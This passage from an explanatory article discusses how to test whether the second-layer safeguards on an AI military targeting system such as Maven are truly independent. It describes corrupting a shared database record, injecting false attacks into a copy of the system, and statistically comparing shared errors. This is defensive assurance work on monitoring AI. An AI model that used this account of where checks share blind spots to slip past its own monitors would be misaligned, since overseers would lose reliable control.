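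Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a safeguard may itself need AI, for example to interpret images. But they want simpler or different systems to guard it in turn, ending with conventional software that engineers can examine fully. Such software could enforce the expiry dates for target records discussed earlier. It would not share a language model's mistakes, although it could not recognise a school.

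### Evidence that a second check is independent

Testers can trace where each system gets its data, then change a shared record in a copy of the database, for example by relabeling a known hospital as a barracks. If the rechecking tool then accepts the hospital as a target, it depends on that record, even if it is supposed to read other sources. For early warning, they could feed a false attack into a copy of the processing system and check that the direct sensor displays remain clear.

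Testers also need to compare the second check's mistakes with Maven's on realistic cases. Suppose the second check is wrong on 5 percent of all cases. If its errors are unrelated to Maven's, it should also be wrong on about 5 percent of the cases Maven gets wrong, or one or two in 30. If testers found 12 shared mistakes in those 30 cases, the second check would be failing on 40 percent of the cases where it was most needed. Finding only one or two would be encouraging but could not rule out a rare shared fault.

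The cases should include real sites that analysts misidentified, with the records as they stood at the time, as well as sites they identified correctly. Minab is a poor test because the developers built the new tools after learning what had gone wrong there. The testers should also impose the time limit that staff would face in war and count a late answer as a miss, since the commander would already have had to decide without it.
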